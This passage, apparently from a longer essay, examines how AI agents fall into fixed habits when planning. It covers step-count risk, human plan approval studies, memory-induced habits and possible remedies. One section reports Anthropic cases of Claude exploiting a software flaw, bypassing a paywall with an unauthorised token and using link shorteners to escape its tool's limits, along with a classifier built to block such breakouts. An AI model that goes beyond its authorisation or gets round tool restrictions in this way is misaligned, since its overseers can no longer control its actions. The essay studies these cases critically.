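| Give permission to the accountant's old address | no | yes | yes |

A reviewer can test whether a plan works by running it on a copy of the data. To check whether it does too much, they can list everything it would change and look for the part of the request that covers each change. Judging how much effort the plan wastes is harder, because the reviewer needs an easier plan to compare it with, and a fixated planner is the least likely to suggest one.

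A plan's cost only has to be near the lowest, so a tiny excess is no reason to reject it. In *CostBench*, the travel-booking test, some agents often missed the cheapest plan but overspent by a trivial amount.

The main risk from a set effect is an inefficient plan if the old method still works, or a failed one if it doesn't. Set effects have no obvious connection with doing more than the user asked. The public-link plan in the table is as short as the best plan, so choosing the shortest plan wouldn't rule it out.

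### Length and risk

Extra steps matter more when a step can do harm. As an illustration, suppose that each step has a 1 percent chance of causing some harm, such as overwriting the wrong file, and that the steps are independent. The chance that a plan of n steps causes harm at least once is

1 − 0.99ⁿ,

which comes to 9.6 percent for 10 steps and 22.2 percent for 25. An agent that takes 25 steps where 10 would do has more than doubled the risk, even if it finishes the job correctly.

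The 1 percent figure is invented, and real steps vary widely in risk. Ten steps that only read files, at 0.1 percent each, carry a total risk of about 1 percent. A single payment with a 5 percent chance of going to the wrong account carries five times that risk. Errors in different steps are also probably not independent. If an agent has misread the request, most of its steps may go wrong for the same reason, and adding fifteen more raises the risk by less than the formula predicts.

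A more serious objection is that some extra steps are checks, which lower the risk. For example, an agent could add five checks that only read data, at 0.1 percent risk each, to the ten steps at 1 percent each. If the checks prevent four-fifths of the harm, the risk from each original step falls to 0.2 percent, and the fifteen-step plan carries a total risk of 2.5 percent, about a quarter of the ten-step plan's. Real agents do add useful checks. In the bug fixes that Goel and colleagues examined, most of the extra lines were tests.

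Someone who judged plans by length alone would tend to cut the checks, since the task can finish without them. It is probably more useful to count the steps the agent can't undo and look at what it checks before each one.

### What a person approving a plan can see

An obvious safeguard is to have a person approve the plan before the agent starts. *Plan-Then-Execute* (He, Demartini and Gadiraju, 2025) tested this with 248 people and six everyday tasks. An agent using GPT-3.5-turbo wrote a plan and carried it out step by step in a simulation. About half of the participants could edit the plan, and about half could correct the agent's actions during execution, so that some could do both and some could do neither.

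The researchers chose six tasks, three where the agent's plan was correct and three where it was flawed. They asked all participants whether they trusted the plan to give a correct outcome. The table shows the answers of the 127 people who could not edit the plans, and how often the agent got the right result when nobody intervened.

| Task | Agent's plan | People who trusted it | Right result, no intervention |
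|---|---|---|---|
| Exchange currency | flawed | 84% | 0% |
| Pay a credit card | flawed | 84% | 78% |
| Book a TV repair | flawed | 94% | 44% |
| Set alarms | correct | 95% | 95% |
| Book flights | correct | 86% | 98% |
| Plan a trip to Japan | correct | 81% | 6% |

On average, people trusted 87 percent of the flawed plans and 87 percent of the correct ones, so they scored zero on the measure of discrimination used earlier for users' corrections. Their approval was evidence that a plan looked reasonable, but not that it was correct.

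Some of the flawed plans had only mild faults, though. The agent still made the credit card payment correctly in 78 percent of cases, so the people who trusted that plan were often right about the outcome. The currency plan failed more clearly. It put the user's two transactions into one step, but the agent could carry out only one action per step, so one transaction never happened. The tutorial had explained this rule, but a newcomer could easily forget such a technical detail.

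For the trip to Japan, by contrast, the plan was correct, but the agent usually chose an itinerary that didn't match the request when it carried the plan out. Nobody could have caught this by reading the plan. When people could correct the agent's actions, the share of correct results rose from 6 percent to only 23 percent.

Editing didn't reliably help either. On a five-point scale, the plans' average quality was 3.8 without editing and 3.6 to 3.7 with it. Editing improved the currency plan a little, and the agent then completed both transactions in 10 to 13 percent of cases instead of none. But the three plans that were already correct fell from 5 to between 4.3 and 4.8. For the alarms, the share of correct results fell from about 92 percent to about 79 percent.

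People deleted steps 394 times and added them 183 times. Most people do the reverse with Lego, adding more than they remove. The difference is perhaps because a finished plan has plenty to delete and the interface had a button for it. The deletions shouldn't be counted as successful simplifying, given what happened to the correct plans. Some deletions may have removed details that the agent needed.

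Supervising each action could also make the work longer. In the TV repair task, with an unedited plan, the agent's actions exactly matched the reference sequence in 44 percent of cases when it ran alone and in 12 percent when a person supervised it. The share of correct results hardly changed, at 44 percent alone and 42 percent supervised. He and colleagues attribute such gaps to harmless extra actions, such as searches, and to failed attempts at an action, which prevent an exact match without making the result wrong.

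These results come from an old model and from tasks in which no real money was at stake, although participants earned a small bonus for each good plan and each correct result. Better models make fewer planning mistakes, but people may be no better at spotting the ones that remain. People involved in both planning and execution also had a higher mental load. Participants with more experience of automatic assistants were slightly worse at judging whether the final result was right (a correlation of −0.20), so familiarity with such tools may not help.

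Participants in this experiment could have found the flaws by comparing the plan with the request and the rules. None of the flaws was a missed shortcut. A reviewer checking whether a plan is needlessly long has to think of a shorter one without help, because the agent shows only the plan it chose. That is presumably harder, and reading the agent's plan first may make it harder still.

*Innovating with Generative AI* (De Freitas, Israeli and colleagues, 2026), a review of research on how people develop new products, describes how a model's ideas can stay in a reader's mind and crowd out alternatives the reader would otherwise have remembered. Telling people to make their ideas more varied has almost no effect, although it works well on models. De Freitas and colleagues also report that people check a recommendation less carefully when the model gives reasons for it, and they suggest withholding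 the reasons while people screen ideas.

For agents, this suggests that reviewers should sketch their own plan before they open the agent's, and read the agent's justification last. Trying this takes little effort, but the evidence comes from studies of product ideas, and choosing among product ideas differs from approving a list of tool calls.

Reviewers also bring habits from other software. In *Trapped by Expectations*, 450 people each discussed one of six decisions with ChatGPT, on subjects such as public safety and diet. People with extensive search engine experience wrote structured queries and changed them little. Frequent users of virtual assistants preferred commands, while frequent ChatGPT users adjusted their approach more often. The researchers call this functional fixedness, although a habit of phrasing requests in one way is at least as close to a mental set. They measured people's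 experience rather than assigning it, so other differences between the groups could explain the pattern.

The same people did adapt when the system disappointed them, writing more detailed prompts in more varied language. This fits the difference between Luchins's extinction and critical problems, since people are quicker to change a method that has failed than one that merely wastes effort. A long plan that works doesn't disappoint the reviewer, so they have no reason to look for another.

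### When the simple option was to stop

Sometimes the simplest thing an agent can do is stop and tell the user why. Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (9 October 2026) describes four groups of cases in which Claude did something else. Claude exploited a basic software flaw to run commands on a server, submitted a sensitive form on a real website, bypassed a restriction to reach data that required a token or a fee, and used link shorteners to escape the limits of its own page-fetching tool.

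Kanchwala reports in *Anthropic Says Claude Bypassed Paywall To Pull Georgia Vote-Count Data Without Authorisation* that Claude, seeking vote counts from the US state of Georgia, requested a token that let it query a dashboard whose data is normally sold. No human had authorised this. The data were publicly available totals, and Claude neither opened nor changed any voter registration records. The simple option was to tell the user that the data cost money and ask whether they wanted to pay.

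This plan fails on only one of the three properties, because it went beyond what anyone had allowed. It worked, and it need not have been long, since requesting a token may take a single call. Stopping stays within the request but leaves the task unfinished. A score that counts only finished tasks would therefore rank the workaround above stopping, and training on such a score would favour workarounds.

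Nobody has shown that a set effect caused any of these actions. Habit is a possible explanation, because an agent that has just fetched twenty pages may treat a paywall as one more page to fetch. The agent may just as well have learned in training to put finishing the task above almost everything else, or may not have understood that the fee meant it was not allowed in without paying. To separate habit from the other explanations, an experimenter could place the same paywall at the start of some runs and after twenty successful downloads in others. If the agent got round it equally often in both, the downloads would not explain the behaviour.

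It is also unclear how common such actions are. Anthropic gives neither the number of incidents nor the share of runs in which they occurred, as Rijo (2026) points out in *Anthropic cuts web access in all internal tests after 4 Claude workarounds*. Anthropic describes the real-world impact of the cases it has found so far as minimal.

Approving the plan in advance would probably not have prevented the Georgia case. "Download the vote counts from the state's website" looks harmless, and the agent may discover the fee only after it has started. This kind of failure needs a check on individual actions. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* describes one such check, a classifier that watches for attempts to break out of a test environment and for unexpected internet access. When it flags an attempt, it blocks the tool call before it runs, ends the task and alerts a person.

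Rijo reports that Anthropic's new tooling blocked every case in the October report, and that the company has switched off live internet access in its internal evaluations until it confirms that the tooling is reliable. Blocking known cases is a fairly weak test, because developers can design a tool with those cases in mind. A stronger test would mix new cases with ordinary actions that the tool should allow.

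### Remedies and their costs

If a habit comes from earlier in the conversation, the most direct remedy is to plan without that conversation. In *MemTrapBench*, the collection of conversations with planted habits, each model also answered every final question with no history, which gives an idea of how much this could help. The table gives the average scores across all four kinds of trap, and its last column shows the points gained from AdaptiveMem, the warning prompt mentioned earlier. LightMem and EverMemOS are two of the memory systems the researchers tried.

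| Model | Earlier conversation | Average score | Gain with AdaptiveMem |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Flash | none | 85.16 | |
| Gemini 3 Flash | in full | 60.68 | 11.8 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | through LightMem | 70.11 | 14.9 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | through EverMemOS | 71.17 | 11.3 |
| Qwen3-30B | none | 81.83 | |
| Qwen3-30B | in full | 70.99 | 4.2 |
| Qwen3-30B | through LightMem | 70.13 | 2.5 |
| Qwen3-30B | through EverMemOS | 66.47 | 2.6 |

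Removing the conversation raised Gemini's average by about 24 points and Qwen's by about 11, more than twice AdaptiveMem's improvement over the full history. It also requires less computation, since the model has less text to read. But the test favors a fresh start because the researchers made sure every final question could be answered on its own. An agent halfway through a real job needs the history to know which files it has moved and what the user has ruled out.

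A summary could pass on those facts, but it may pass on the habit too. SimpleMem, another memory system, compresses the conversation before the model sees it, and Gemini averaged 54.69 with it, lower than with the full text. A safer handover would list the facts and the user's constraints but leave out the methods the agent has been using. Nobody seems to have measured how well that works, and it wouldn't change a habit learned in training.

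AdaptiveMem keeps the history and instructs the model to identify the current task from the latest message alone, then use only the earlier material that clearly bears on that task. It also instructs the model not to overuse this check. These instructions are more specific than Luchins's "Don't be blind", which warned pupils without telling them what to do. They add a few hundred words of input per question.

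The largest gain, 14.9 points for Gemini with LightMem, would bring that combination to about 85, almost the same as with no history. This sum is approximate because the gains come from a random sample of 200 questions and the averages from the whole collection. For Qwen, the same prompt recovered only about a fifth of the loss. The effect of the instruction to switch tools after a failure also varied a lot between models.

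The prompt didn't seem to make the models neglect useful history. On LongMemEval, an ordinary test of memory, it raised the score in four of six combinations of model and memory system and left the other two unchanged. A bigger doubt is that AdaptiveMem warns about four risks by name, and *MemTrapBench* sorts its questions into the same four, so the researchers knew which traps the models would face. A habit that nobody had anticipated might be harder to correct.

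Asking for several plans before choosing one addresses a different weakness, which is that the model stops searching too early. If, hypothetically, a model found the short plan on 30 percent of its attempts, five independent attempts would include it at least once 83 percent of the time, and the agent could easily pick it out by counting steps. However, attempts in one conversation aren't independent because each plan influences the next, as with GPT-4o's fitness products. Separate conversations avoid that problem, but a habit from training could still affect all five attempts.

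The closest measurements for this remedy come from other tasks. Listing options before planning made GPT-4's solutions in *MacGyver* somewhat more efficient. It was also associated with better results in *CostBench*, although this may be because better models listed more plans. The remedy adds roughly one planning call per plan, which is little if the plan saves twenty tool calls but wasteful if the whole task takes two.

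A stated limit, such as "use at most eight tool calls", is easy to add, but choosing the number is harder because whoever sets it needs some idea of how long the short plan is. A limit that is too high changes nothing, and one that is too low may lead the agent to drop its checks or give up. The hard limits on reasoning in ReasoningTrap had a similar drawback, since they helped on the altered problems but did more damage on the originals. An instruction without a number may be safer. One such instruction discouraged o3 from using brute force on mathematical puzzles and did not lower its accuracy.

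Developers can also train a model against contextual inertia, the tendency to carry an established approach into a new task. One way to do this with reinforcement learning would be to have the model answer each question with and without the earlier conversation, and reward it when the conversation doesn't make the answer worse. Some questions would have to depend on the conversation, or the model could earn the reward by always ignoring it. Only developers can do this, and the training is expensive, but it doesn't add to the cost of each task afterwards.

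Zhu and colleagues trained a small model with a penalty for unnecessary edits, and their result gives some reason for optimism. But the training targeted a general tendency to do too much, so the result is only indirect evidence about habits a model picks up during a conversation.

These results use different measures and mostly come from single questions, puzzles and code repairs, so we can't use them to rank the remedies for an agent with a long plan. A fresh context seems sensible to try first for a habit formed in the conversation, provided that someone can supply the necessary facts, because it has the largest measured effect and takes little effort.

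### Asking for a simpler way

The easiest remedy is to ask the agent, "Is there a simpler way?", but this wording implies that there is one. A model that tends to go along with its user may then find something to remove from the plan even if every part is needed.

Suppose an agent writes 100 plans, of which 20 are needlessly long and 80 are already as simple as they can be (again, the numbers are invented). When asked for a simpler way, the agent correctly shortens 12 of the 20 long plans but drops a necessary step from 8 of the 80 simple ones.

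| Plans | Number | Shortened correctly | Broken |
|---|---|---|---|
| Needlessly long | 20 | 12 | 0 |
| Already the simplest | 80 | 0 | 8 |

An experimenter who tested only the long plans would report that the question works 60 percent of the time and never does harm. In use, it would improve twelve plans and break eight. That is worthwhile only if the harm from a broken plan is less than 1.5 times the benefit of a shortened one. Shortening a plan might save a few tool calls, while a missing step could lose a customer's order, so the question could easily do more harm than good.

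The agent in this example changes 60 percent of the long plans and only 10 percent of the simple ones. It still does harm because there are so many simple plans that even a low error rate produces many mistakes. A better planner makes this worse, because fewer of its plans need shortening.

Experiments suggest that this danger is real. When Goel and colleagues had models look for unneeded code in their own changes, the models also removed needed code. People made similar mistakes in *Plan-Then-Execute*, where letting them edit plans made the correct ones worse.

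A fair test would therefore include plans that are already as simple as possible, in about the proportion that the agent produces them, and count broken plans as well as shortened ones. It would also include a control in which the user only asks the agent to go over the plan again, since the agent might find the shortcut without a hint. Plans in which a necessary step looks superfluous would be the most revealing. For example, if a plan copies a database, checks the copy and deletes the original, an agent asked whether there is a simpler way could leave out the check, but it should answer no because the check is necessary.
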